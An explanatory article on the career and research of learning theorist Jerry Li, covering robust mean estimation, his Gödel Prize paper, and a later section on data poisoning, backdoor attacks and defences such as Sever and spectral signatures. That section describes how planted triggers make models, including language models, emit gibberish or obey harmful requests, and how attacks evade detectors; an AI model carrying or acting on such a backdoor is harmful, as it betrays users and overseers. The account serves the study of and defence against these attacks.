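# Jerry Li: career and research in robust statistics, machine learning and quantum learning

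## Who is Jerry Li, and where has he worked?

Jerry Li is a theoretical computer scientist and associate professor at the University of Washington in Seattle. His field is learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can learn from data and how much data and computing time it needs. He is best known for "Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability", a paper on estimating averages and similar quantities from data that an adversary has partly corrupted. The paper won Li and his five co-authors the 2026 Gödel Prize, an annual award for outstanding papers in theoretical computer science.

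The European Association for Theoretical Computer Science (EATCS), one of the two bodies that give the prize, credited the six in *The 2026 Gödel Prize* (2026) with resolving a longstanding problem in robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points cannot ruin. The problem had been open since the 1960s, according to the Allen School (2026), the University of Washington's computer science school. Li told the school that earlier algorithms either took far too long to run or gave useless error guarantees once each data point carried many measurements. He also called the paper's techniques the cornerstone of a new subfield, "algorithmic robust statistics". Li was describing his own paper, but the prize committee's praise was about as strong. It wrote that the work "fundamentally changed our understanding" of what algorithms can do here. The school dates the result to 2019,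 the year of the journal version, but Li and his co-authors first presented it at a conference in 2016.

Jerry Li, who signed his doctoral thesis as Jerry Zheng Li, shares his name with other published researchers. An online bibliography, *Jerry Li*, separates his work from theirs and lists at least 93 papers from between 2013 and 2025. It often lists a preprint and its conference version separately, so the number of distinct works is smaller.

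### Student years

Li earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics from the University of Washington in 2013, then a master's in 2014 and a doctorate in 2018 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to the University of Washington's *Jerry Li* profile.

Li writes on his homepage that as an undergraduate he studied branching programs, diagrams that evaluate a logical formula by testing one variable at a time. In his first papers, which had little to do with statistics, he worked with Paul Beame, Sudeepa Roy and Dan Suciu to apply these diagrams to model counting, which means counting the true-or-false assignments that satisfy a formula. Databases with uncertain entries use such counts to calculate how probable the answer to a query is. The four proved that the standard exact counting programs need exponential time on some formulas that arise from database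 queries, even when a method that works directly on the query is fast. Beame is now Li's colleague in the university's theory group.

Li wrote his master's thesis at MIT under Nir Shavit, who works on computing with many processors at once. Their best-known joint paper, with Dan Alistarh and Justin Kopinsky, is on the SprayList (2015), a new kind of priority queue. A priority queue is a data structure that returns the most urgent item first. When many processors share one, they all try to remove the same front item and slow each other down. In the SprayList, each processor takes a short random walk through the front part of the list and removes the item where it lands. Processors sometimes get the fifth or tenth most urgent item, but they rarely collide. The paper won its conference's Best Artifact Award, a prize for the accompanying software.

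Alistarh and Li then turned to machine learning. When several machines train a neural network together, they repeatedly send each other gradients, which are long lists of numbers that specify how to adjust the network. Sending these lists can take longer than the computation. QSGD (2017), which they wrote with Demjan Grubić, Ryota Tomioka and Milan Vojnovic, compresses the lists by rounding each number at random to one of a few levels. If the only levels are 0 and 1, the number 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so the rounded value is 0.3 on average. Using fewer levels reduces traffic but makes training noisier, and the user can choose how many to use. The work also led to a patent.

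For his doctorate, Li moved to a new advisor, Ankur Moitra, who works on the theory of machine learning. He did the prize-winning work during his doctorate, partly as an intern at Microsoft Research Cambridge, as the Allen School notes. His 370-page thesis, *Principled approaches to robust machine learning and beyond*, presents two general methods for learning from data to which an adversary has added points (Li, 2018). He proves theorems about these methods and tests them on real data.

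### Microsoft

In the fall of 2018 Li was the VMware Research Fellow at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley. He then joined Microsoft Research in Redmond, near Seattle, and by the summer of 2019 he was supervising interns. An early Microsoft Research staff profile lists him as a research scientist in the Machine Learning and Optimization Group. He later became a principal researcher.

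The group was small and mathematical. Its 2017 hiring call, Microsoft Research's *Algorithms machine learning and optimization we are hiring*, lists six full-time members, three of whom (Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Sébastien Bubeck and Ilya Razenshteyn) later wrote papers with Li. WebsEdge's short portrait, *Microsoft Research AI*, describes the group's work as designing new algorithms and answering basic questions in learning and optimization (finding the best settings for a system's parameters).

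Li's last group at Microsoft was Machine Learning Foundations, led by Bubeck and later renamed PhysAGI. Among other things, the group tried to explain why deep learning works. One member, a specialist in high-dimensional probability, said in a Microsoft Research profile that this was the main goal of his research.

In his early Microsoft profile, Li said he wanted to use mathematics to make real machine learning systems more robust. While at Microsoft, he gave a talk, *Efficient Algorithms for High Dimensional Robust Learning*, on the theory of learning from corrupted data and a defence against planted behaviour in neural networks. He also contributed to ETHICS, a dataset that tests language models on moral judgements.

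Two papers from his last years at Microsoft deal with language models as tools. "Automatic Prompt Optimization with 'Gradient Descent' and Beam Search" (2023), with Reid Pryzant as first author, automates the trial and error of writing a prompt, the instructions given to a model. A language model receives examples that the current prompt got wrong, criticizes the prompt in plain English, and then rewrites it to address the criticism. The program keeps the best few rewrites and repeats the cycle. The title puts "Gradient Descent" in quotation marks because the criticism serves the purpose of a gradient in ordinary training, but the method doesn't compute any derivatives.

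KITAB (2024), by Marah Abdin, Li and six others, tests whether language models can retrieve information that meets stated conditions. A typical question requires the model to list all the books by a given author that were published between two dates, or whose titles begin with a certain letter. These questions are useful because a program can check every title in the answer and count the titles the model left out.

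### Return to Washington

In the fall of 2019, while at Microsoft, Li taught a course on robust machine learning at his old university, the University of Washington. He later recorded video lectures that expand on part of it. The university's *New faculty 2024* (2024) lists him as an associate professor in the Allen School, and in January 2026 his homepage specified that the position was without tenure. QuantumX, the university's network for quantum research, also welcomed him as new faculty, a sign that his interests had shifted considerably since his early Microsoft profile, which does not contain the word "quantum".

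One official notice contradicts this account. In *IFML Researcher Jerry Li Awarded 2026 Gödel Prize* (July 7, 2026), the University of Texas at Austin's computer science department congratulated Li as one of its associate professors and a founding senior researcher of the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML). But the Allen School called him one of its own professors in its article on the prize, published the month after the award ceremony, and the University of Washington theory group still lists him among its faculty on a page that includes papers from October 2026. IFML is based in Austin but has members from several institutions, so the Texas department may have mistaken his membership of the institute for a faculty post. The later Washington pages make a move to Texas unlikely but don't quite rule it out.

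### Collaborators

Li almost always works with coauthors. Most of his papers list authors alphabetically, as is usual in theoretical computer science, so the order of names doesn't show who contributed what.

He began his work on corrupted data with the five people who share the Gödel Prize with him: Moitra at MIT, Ilias Diakonikolas at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Daniel Kane at the University of California San Diego, Alistair Stewart, whom the Allen School describes as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Southern California, and Gautam Kamath. Kamath was at the University of Waterloo and was due to move to New York University in the fall of 2026, according to NYU's *Gautam Kamath Awarded 2026 Gödel Prize* (2026). The six also wrote two follow-up papers, one to show that the method works in practice and one to sharpen its accuracy, and in 2021 they published an essay on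 the subject for computer scientists in general.

Samuel Hopkins became Li's second regular collaborator in this area in 2018. They used Sum-of-Squares, a powerful but slow family of algorithms based on polynomial inequalities, to separate data from several overlapping sources. They also studied how hard the estimation problem is in principle. Li has worked mostly on faster algorithms with Kevin Tian, who was an intern in 2020.

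Li's work with Tian includes list learning, where most of the data are bad and only a fraction α is trustworthy. No algorithm can give a single reliable answer, since the bad points may look like several plausible datasets, but it can return a short list of about 1/α candidate means, one of which is close to the truth. *Faster and Simpler Algorithms for List Learning* (2021), which Li wrote with Diakonikolas, Kane, Daniel Kongsgaard and Tian, gives an algorithm whose running time is roughly nd/α + 1/α⁶ for n points with d measurements each. The fastest earlier algorithm also ran in nearly linear time when α was large, but quickly became impractical as α shrank. Sidhanth Mohanty, one of the earlier algorithm's inventors, was Li's intern the following year.

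Li's main collaborators in quantum learning, the study of what experiments can reveal about a quantum system, also began working with him as Microsoft interns. Sitan Chen interned in the summer of 2019 and at first worked with him on data from untrustworthy sources. Their first quantum paper, written with Bubeck, followed in 2020. Allen Liu interned in 2021 and 2022. Li lists nine research interns between 2019 and 2023. He also lists two members of Microsoft's AI residency programme, Hadi Salman and Tony Duan, who worked with him on image classifiers that resist small malicious changes to their input.

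Scott Geng is a more recent co-author who works with Li on language models. In the first days of October 2026, Li posted three papers: one with Geng and others on getting more varied answers out of a language model, one with Chen and others on quantum states, and one with Tian and others on a standard score for image generators. He also still works on his first subject, robust statistics, and gave a talk entitled "A decade of algorithmic robust statistics" at the Joint Statistical Meetings in August 2025, listed on the programme page JSM's *Jerry Li* (2025).

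### The ideas behind the work

Most of this research rests on a few concepts from statistics and computing. In a medical clinic's records, for example, each patient is a data point, and the number of measurements per patient is the dimension, d. If the clinic records only height and weight, d is 2, but a genetic test can raise it to hundreds of thousands. The mean of the data is a list of d averages, one for each measurement.

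Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, by averaging their squared distances from the mean. When each data point has more than one measurement, the spread depends on the direction. Suppose the clinic rescales height and weight so that each has variance 1, and tall patients tend to be heavy, with a correlation of 0.6. The combined score (height + weight)/√2 then has variance 1.6, while (height − weight)/√2 has variance 0.4. Each score corresponds to a direction through the cloud of data points.

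The covariance matrix, Σ, is a d-by-d table that contains the variance in every direction. If v is a direction, written as a list of d weights whose squares add up to 1, the variance along v is vᵀΣv. The direction of greatest variance is the top eigenvector of Σ. In the example, it is the direction in which height and weight rise together. A computer can find it quickly even when d is large.

"Quickly" here means with an efficient algorithm, one whose running time grows at most like a fixed power of the size of the input. If the time grows like d³, where d is the number of measurements, doubling d makes the program take eight times as long, which is tolerable. An algorithm that has to try every combination of two options per measurement needs 2ᵈ steps. For 100 measurements, that would take about 40,000 years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second.

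A worst-case guarantee is a promise about accuracy that holds for every input the assumptions allow, including one designed by an adversary who fully knows the algorithm. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Li justifies this strict standard by pointing out that people now use machine learning where security matters and train it on data they cannot vouch for. The mean fails this standard. If a clerk at a clinic with 100 patients types 1,700 centimetres for one who is 170 centimetres tall, the mean height rises by 15.3 centimetres, and a larger false entry would move it further, without limit. The median, the height of the patient in the middle of the ranking, hardly changes, so statisticians have long had a good remedy for a single measurement. Li and his co-authors worked on the harder case in which there are many measurements and the false records are wrong by only a little in each.

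## How did he and his co-authors learn accurately from corrupted data?

The basic problem concerns a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution that many measurements roughly follow. In d dimensions, its mean and covariance matrix describe it completely. An adversary inspects n points drawn from a Gaussian with an unknown mean, then replaces a fraction ε of them with arbitrary points. An algorithm has to estimate the mean without knowing which points are false. In the simplest version, the variance is known to be 1 in every direction.

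Some error is unavoidable, even with one measurement per point and unlimited data. Two Gaussians whose means differ by about ε overlap so much that an adversary who controls a fraction ε of the data can make one look like the other. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) gave an efficient algorithm whose error is close to this limit and does not grow with the dimension.

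### Why the older methods failed

For a single measurement, the median has an error of order ε, which is as good as possible. An obvious extension to d measurements is to take the median of each one separately. Each median may be off by about ε, and by Pythagoras's theorem the d errors combine to about ε√d. If ε is 0.1 and d is 10,000, the combined error is about ten standard deviations.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data points, is also quick to compute. But Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) proved in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* that an adversary can raise its error to order ε√d as well.

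The Tukey median avoids this loss, with an error of order ε in any dimension. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on one side of any flat cut through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. However, Hopkins and Li (2017) note in *Mixture Models, Robustness, and Sum of Squares Proofs* that it is NP-hard to compute and that the best known algorithms take time exponential in d.

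Throwing away distant points is not enough either. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical Gaussian point lies about √d = 100 from the mean, although it is rarely more than 3 away in any one direction chosen beforehand. An adversary can therefore put all the false points at a single spot 100 from the mean, where each is at an ordinary distance but together they shift the mean by 10.

### The filter

Outliers can move the mean far only if they lie in a similar direction from it, which also increases the variance in that direction. Suppose a fraction ε of the points lies at distance R from the true mean, all on the same side. They move the mean by about εR and add about εR² to the variance. To move the mean by s, they must add about s²/ε to the variance in that direction. If no direction has much extra variance, the ordinary mean is safe to use. The top eigenvector of the covariance matrix gives the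 direction with the most variance, so the algorithm does not have to check every direction.

The filter works as follows:

1. Discard any points that lie absurdly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points.
3. Find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1.
4. If the difference is at most of order ε log(1/ε), return the mean and stop.
5. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction, remove the points beyond a threshold, and go back to step 2.

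The algorithm chooses its threshold, T, so that most of the points it removes are bad. In any direction, at most a fraction 2e^(−T²/2) of a Gaussian lies more than T from its mean. The algorithm searches for a T beyond which more than 8e^(−T²/2) of the data lies, apart from small correction terms. At T = 3, for example, the two fractions are 2.2% and 8.9%, so at least about three quarters of the points removed there are bad.

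Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists whenever the variance is too large, because outliers that thinned out as fast as a Gaussian's tails could not have raised the variance so much. The filter removes some good points but always removes more bad ones. Each round therefore leaves a cleaner dataset, and the number of rounds grows only a little faster than d.

The logarithm in step 4 appears because the adversary can delete good points. The most extreme fraction ε of a Gaussian lies roughly √(2 log(1/ε)) or more from the mean. Deleting it changes the variance by about ε log(1/ε), so the filter must tolerate a difference of that size. By the formula above, outliers within this tolerance can move the mean by about ε√log(1/ε), which is the paper's guarantee. For ε = 0.1 this is about 0.15, times a constant, whether d is 10 or 10,000. The algorithm needs about d/ε² points,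 ignoring logarithmic factors, which is roughly the number needed for the same accuracy with clean data.

### A worked example

Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction, ε is 0.1, and the adversary puts all the outliers at one point a distance R from the true mean. The mean of the data shifts by 0.1R. The variance in the direction of the outliers becomes 0.9 + 0.09R², where 0.9 comes from the spread of the good points and 0.09R² from the gap between them and the outliers.

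At R = 10, the outliers shift the mean by 1 and raise the variance to 9.9, which triggers the filter. With T = 4, the paper's rule removes points more than about 6.8 from the shifted mean, since it adds a margin of 2.8 to T to allow for error in the mean itself. The outliers lie 9 from the shifted mean, so the filter removes all of them, along with only a few good points in a billion. In the next round, the variance is close to 1 and the filter returns an accurate mean.

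At R = 1, the mean shifts by 0.1 and the variance is 0.99. The filter stops and leaves the outliers in the data, but they do little harm because an error of order ε is unavoidable. The false points at distance 100 in 10,000 dimensions, which looked ordinary by distance alone, raise the variance along their direction to about 901.

### Unknown covariance

If the true covariance is unknown, a variance of 9.9 may come from outliers or from the natural spread of the data. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore estimate the covariance before the mean. They pair up the points, subtract one point in each pair from the other and divide by √2, which gives data with the same covariance but a mean of zero.

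They then use the same filtering idea to estimate the covariance. Just as outliers that distort the mean inflate the variance, outliers that distort the variance inflate the fourth moments, which are averages of products of four measurements. The algorithm finds a quadratic function of the measurements whose values vary more than they would for a Gaussian, removes the points where the function's values are extreme, and repeats. It then uses the estimated covariance to rescale the data so that the variance is about 1 in every direction, and estimates the mean as before.

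The method produces a Gaussian within total variation distance O(ε log^(3/2)(1/ε)) of the true one. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The method needs about d²/ε² points, which is close to the minimum because a covariance matrix has about d²/2 separate entries. The analysis in the first version of the paper required d³/ε².

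The paper also covers yes-or-no data and some mixtures of distributions, with weaker guarantees. For a mixture of two distributions with independent yes-or-no entries, the error is of order ε^(1/6). When 1% of the data is corrupted, that is about 0.46 out of a maximum of 1, before multiplying by a constant factor.

### The concurrent work of Lai, Rao and Vempala

Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech, independently found another efficient algorithm and presented it at the same 2016 conference as the prize-winning paper. It also uses the covariance matrix, but reduces the number of dimensions. It discards distant points, then splits the directions into a low-variance half and a high-variance half. Outliers cannot have moved the mean much in the low-variance half, so the algorithm uses the ordinary mean there. It repeats this process on the high-variance half until one dimension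 remains, then takes the median.

For a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the error is of order ε√log d, which grows very slowly with the dimension d. With ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000, √log d is about 3.0 and √log(1/ε) is about 1.5, so this bound is about twice the ε√log(1/ε) bound, ignoring constants.

The gap is wider when the covariance is unknown. Lai and colleagues' error in estimating the mean is then of order √(ε log d), or ε^(3/4)√log d with more data and a small enough ε, while the prize-winning paper's error stays close to ε. For ε = 0.01, √ε is ten times as large as ε. But Lai and colleagues' algorithm works for any distribution with bounded fourth moments, a much broader class than the Gaussians and few other families covered by the prize-winning paper. Both groups deserve credit for avoiding an error that grows in proportion to √d.

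### From theorem to program

In 1997 Peter Huber, one of the founders of robust statistics, complained that the field's recent methods seemed unusable even on a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns. Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues addressed this problem in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2018), which first appeared in 2017. They found that a naive version of their filter often removed no outliers because its thresholds were too conservative. They changed it to measure distances from the median instead of the mean, and adjusted the threshold until the filter removed between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points.

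They tested the mean filter on artificial data with ε = 0.1, 100 to 400 dimensions and 1,000 points per dimension. They chose the outliers' distributions so that no single point stood out. The errors of the ordinary mean, the geometric median, simple pruning and RANSAC (a method based on random subsets of the data) all grew with the dimension. The filter's error almost matched that of the mean of the good points alone, and the algorithm of Lai, Rao and Vempala had the second-lowest error.

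The covariance test used ε = 0.05 and between 10 and 100 dimensions. In the higher dimensions, the filter's error was only about 0.0001 above that of the clean data, while the error of Lai, Rao and Vempala's algorithm was between 0.1 and 2 above it. These are strong results, although Li and his co-authors picked the outliers themselves and had plenty of data.

They also tested the filter on real genetic data. An earlier study of 1,387 Europeans had shown that plotting people's genes along the two directions of greatest variance produces a picture resembling a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues added false points to a 20-dimensional version of the data. Simple pruning no longer produced a recognizable map, but the filter largely restored it. Of the other methods they tried, only Lai, Rao and Vempala's gave a meaningful picture, which the team judged somewhat more distorted than the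 filter's.

The filter also removed some real people, especially from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey. An algorithm that assumes one bell-shaped population cannot distinguish a small, genuine group from a small group of errors, which matters to anyone interested in the small group.

### The thesis and sum-of-squares

The two general methods in Li's doctoral thesis are filtering and convex programming. He also uses filtering there against poisoned training data and backdoors. Convex programming gives each data point a weight instead of keeping or removing it. No weight may be much larger than 1/n, where n is the number of points, and the weighted data must have a variance close to 1 in every direction. Any weights that meet these conditions give an accurate estimate of the mean.

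To find the weights, the algorithm starts with a large region of possible weights and tests a candidate from it. If the candidate fails, the direction of abnormal variance shows which part of the region to cut away. This approach appeared alongside the filter in the 2016 paper and at first needed fewer points than the filter did, but its search procedure is too slow for most practical uses. In his thesis, Li extends the approach to sparse problems, where only a few of the d measurements matter and an algorithm can work with fewer than d points.

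The thesis also includes his work with Samuel Hopkins on Gaussian mixtures, where the data come from k Gaussians with different means and the task is to find those means. If there are roughly as many clusters as dimensions and the means are at least about k^(1/4) apart, any two points from the same cluster are closer together than two points from different clusters, so a simple algorithm can group neighbours. For more than 15 years no efficient algorithm could handle closer clusters, although in principle the data contain enough information to find the means at a separation of about √log k. Hopkins and Li gave an algorithm that works at a separation of k^γ for any fixed γ above 0.

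They start by testing whether subsets of n/k data points look Gaussian in every direction, based on their variance and the averages of higher powers, up to the t-th. Any subset that passes must overlap with some true cluster, and its mean lies within about 4√t · k^(1/t) of that cluster's mean. Using higher powers makes it possible to separate closer clusters, because for k = 10,000 clusters the factor k^(1/t) falls from 100 at t = 2 to about 3.2 at t = 8.

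There are far too many subsets to test one by one, so the algorithm uses sum-of-squares instead. The proof that a passing subset has a good mean uses only simple inequalities, each of which follows from the fact that a square is never negative. For example, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (p² + q²)(r² + s²) ≥ (pr + qs)², holds because the difference between the two sides is (ps − qr)².

The algorithm computes a "pseudo-distribution" instead of a real subset. This is a mathematical object that satisfies every rule allowed in such simple proofs. It may not correspond to any actual collection of subsets, but an efficient algorithm can find it. Since the proof about the mean relies only on those rules, its conclusion also holds for the pseudo-distribution, and the algorithm can extract the cluster means from it.

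The running time is (dk)^O(1/γ²). For γ = 1/8, the exponent is a constant times 64, so the result is theoretical and the algorithm is too slow for practical use. The same technique reduces the error of robust mean estimation with unknown covariance from order √ε to order ε^(1−1/t) for many distributions besides Gaussians. Other groups obtained similar results at the same time.

### Limits and later work

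The strongest guarantees depend on the good data having a known shape. In 2017, Li and his five co-authors showed that if the good data's variance is only known to be below some limit σ² in every direction, the filter's error is of order σ√ε. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor without further assumptions. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart found evidence that, even for Gaussian data, efficient algorithms cannot improve on an error of order ε√log(1/ε) against an adversary who both adds and deletes points. In their follow-up on accuracy, the six reached an error of order ε, but against a weaker adversary who only adds points.

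The original filter also tolerates only a small fraction of bad data and needs ε as an input. Bateni, Minasyan and Dalalyan (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Robust Estimator of the Mean Vector*, combined the filter with the dimension-reduction idea of Lai, Rao and Vempala. Their estimator withstands any corruption level below one half and needs only an upper limit on ε, but its error bound contains an extra factor of √log d, which they suspect comes from the proof and not the method. Yu Cheng, Diakonikolas and Rong Ge reduced the running time of robust mean estimation from at least nd² to roughly nd for a fixed ε, which is close to the time it takes to read the data.

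The need for large samples is a bigger problem in practice. With 1,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1, d/ε² is 100,000 points. Anderson (2025) tested robust methods with far fewer points in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*. With simple changes to how they prune outliers, several methods were nearly as accurate as the clean data's mean on Gaussian data with a known covariance. The most consistent was quantum entropy scoring, which Li published in 2019 with Yihe Dong and Hopkins. It uses a formula from quantum physics but runs on ordinary computers.

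Anderson also tried the methods on embeddings, the lists of numbers that language and image models use to represent words and pictures. Embeddings need not follow a Gaussian, and the task proved harder, but the modified methods could still improve considerably on the ordinary mean. These results are encouraging, but the theorems don't guarantee them because they don't cover such small samples.

### The Gödel Prize

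Li and his five co-authors received the 2026 Gödel Prize at ICALP, an international conference on theoretical computer science. The prize is formally for the 2019 journal version of their paper. The committee praised the "striking and elegant principle" behind the method in a citation published by SIGACT (2026), the algorithms group of the American computing society ACM and a co-sponsor of the prize. The principle is that if corrupted points distort the mean, they must also cause an abnormally large variance in some direction, which an algorithm can use to find and remove them.

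The committee also credited the paper with helping to launch modern algorithmic robust statistics, but did not mention the concurrent algorithm of Lai, Rao and Vempala.

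## What has he done about attacks on AI systems and about their values?

Li opens his doctoral thesis by arguing that as people use machine learning for more important tasks, its algorithms need to withstand systematic or even malicious errors in the data. In his Microsoft talk on adversarial machine learning, he said the overall goal was algorithms that are provably robust and still perform well in practice. The filter meets this goal for averages and covariances. Trained models are harder to protect, because an attacker can change what a model does without visibly distorting any average.

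### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data to damage or steer the model trained on it. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) adapted the filter to this problem. Li was one of its six authors, as was Jacob Steinhardt, who later worked with him on ETHICS.

Each training point has a gradient, which moves the model's settings in some direction. Training stops when the gradients roughly cancel out. False points can move the model to bad settings only if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction. Sever therefore trains a model as usual, runs a round of the filter on the gradients instead of the data, and trains again on the remaining points.

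If the good points' gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, Sever stops at a parameter setting where the true average gradient is within order σ√ε of zero. As with the filter, this bound does not grow with the dimension. For problems with a single minimum, such as linear regression, the resulting model is close to the best possible one. The guarantee is much weaker for neural networks, since the average gradient can also be near zero at a poor setting.

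Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever with linear models on two real datasets. The first was a drug-discovery dataset of 4,084 points with 410 measurements each. They added false points, equal to 10% of the clean data, that pushed the model towards predicting zero for everything. Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences and 1.23 on clean data. The best of the other defences came close to Sever, but most of the rest did worse than no defence at all because they mainly removed good points.

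The second dataset was a set of Enron emails, which the model had to classify as spam or legitimate. With 1% corruption, Sever misclassified at most 7.34% of the test emails under any of the attacks tried. The other defences had error rates between 13.43% and 20.48%, and the error rate on clean data was 3%.

With 3% corruption, Sever's error rose to 13.53% under the worst attack. The model had classified some of the false emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and Sever could not detect them. They began to do damage only after Sever had removed the others. A third round of removal cut the error to at most 7.4% on all six attacks that had caused trouble. However, the researchers added this round after seeing the failure, and a real defender would not know how many rounds to run.

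### Backdoors and spectral signatures

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model by poisoning its training data, and it appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The model's accuracy on clean data hardly changes, so testing it on such data doesn't expose the attack. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) found that Sever and similar methods could not reliably detect the poisoned examples, and instead examined the network's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes from an image on the way to a label.

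Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the training images with one label and collect their representations from one of the network's later layers.
3. Subtract the average representation and find the top singular vector of the result, which is the direction of greatest variance.
4. Score each image by the square of its projection on that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.
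6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every label, then train a new network on the remaining images.

The method relies on the network to make the poisoned images stand out. Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to pictures of planes and labels them as birds. The mark is a very reliable clue to the label "bird", so training amplifies it in the representations. The method fails on the raw pixels because the natural variety of the images hides the mark.

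Tran and colleagues ran their tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with ten labels and 5,000 training images per label. They picked eight pairs of labels, such as plane and bird. For each pair, they took 250 or 500 images with one label, added a single coloured pixel or a small X or L shape to each, and changed the label to the other one in the pair.

In most runs the network then gave the attacker's label to about 90% or more of the test images containing the trigger, while its accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%. In 9 of the 16 main runs the method removed every poisoned image. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250, too few to keep the backdoor working, and the attack's success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. After retraining, every success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poisoned data.

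To provide this safety, the method also discards some good data. With 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images for each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in total, although accuracy on clean images did not fall.

Tran and colleagues also proved that such scores separate the two groups if neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction and their means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where ε is the poisoned fraction. At ε = 0.05, that distance is about 11σ. The theorem does not show that training a network will produce such a gap. The evidence for that is experimental, so the defence has a weaker guarantee than the filter does for Gaussian data.

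Later researchers have used the method beyond images. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process computer code, where attacks succeeded every time even with 1% of the data poisoned.

### Is a backdoor really an outlier?

The most basic objection came from a team that included Li's collaborators Mądry and Hadi Salman. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argued that a backdoor cannot be told apart from a natural feature without further assumptions. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels correct. The trained network then tended to classify any picture with an added hat as a cat. Some cats in ordinary photographs wear hats, so nothing in the altered cat images marks them as an attack.

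Networks can learn triggers from data that no attacker has altered. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network trained on the original ImageNet label the whole picture "tennis ball". The filter avoids this problem by assuming that the good data have a known shape or limited variance. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images, so every defence against backdoors has to assume something about the images or the attack. The spectral signatures defence assumes that poisoned images lie far from clean ones in the network's representations. An attacker who knows this can design a backdoor that avoids this separation, and later attacks have evaded detectors of this type.

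Khaddaj and colleagues also tested their own version of the spectral method in eight CIFAR-10 experiments. They measured how often the retrained network correctly labelled images containing the trigger. Accuracy was about 85% in two experiments in which the attacker had left the labels correct, but only 31%, 14% and 13% in three of the four with false labels. The team's new defence scored at least 83% in all eight.

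These failures are hard to reconcile with the 2018 results on the same images. The two teams used different networks and attacks, and Khaddaj and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but the results still suggest that the spectral defence is sensitive to the details of an attack. The new defence relies on its own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. It also takes a great deal of computation, as the team trained 100,000 networks for each experiment.

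### A few hundred documents

Attackers may need to control only a tiny fraction of a language model's training data to corrupt the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and used proportionally more text for larger models. Each poisoned document contained the start of a genuine document, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

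The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, and failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they finetuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

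Methods that assume a sizeable corrupted fraction are poorly suited to this. In mean estimation, the damage an adversary can do shrinks as the corrupted fraction ε shrinks, so a few hundred bad points among hundreds of millions would hardly matter. But a backdoor is a rule that the model can learn from a fixed number of examples, however much clean data is in the training set.

Such a backdoor is also harder to find. With a poisoned fraction of 0.00016%, the separation required by Tran and colleagues' theorem rises from 11 standard deviations to about 1,900. Their version for finite datasets also requires the number of poisoned points to exceed roughly the dimension of the representations, which is in the thousands for large language models. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a spectral method might still catch some attacks that don't meet them. But ordinary web text has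 no labels that would divide it into small groups, and the theorems don't guarantee detection here.

Further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor in a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the safety training that companies give models before release.

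### Adversarial examples

An attacker who cannot change the training data can still create an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. Researchers had proposed many defences by 2019, but stronger attacks had broken most of them. Li and his colleagues therefore worked on randomized smoothing, which comes with a proof that no sufficiently small change to the input can alter the answer.

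To classify an image, a smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs an ordinary network on all of them and returns the most common label. A slight change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot change the vote by much. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out exactly how far the image can move before the winner might change. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the top two labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the answer is certain to stay the same within the radius

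R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, if σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, then R is about 0.64. The program estimates the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so there is a small chance, at most 0.1% in these experiments, that it certifies an image wrongly.

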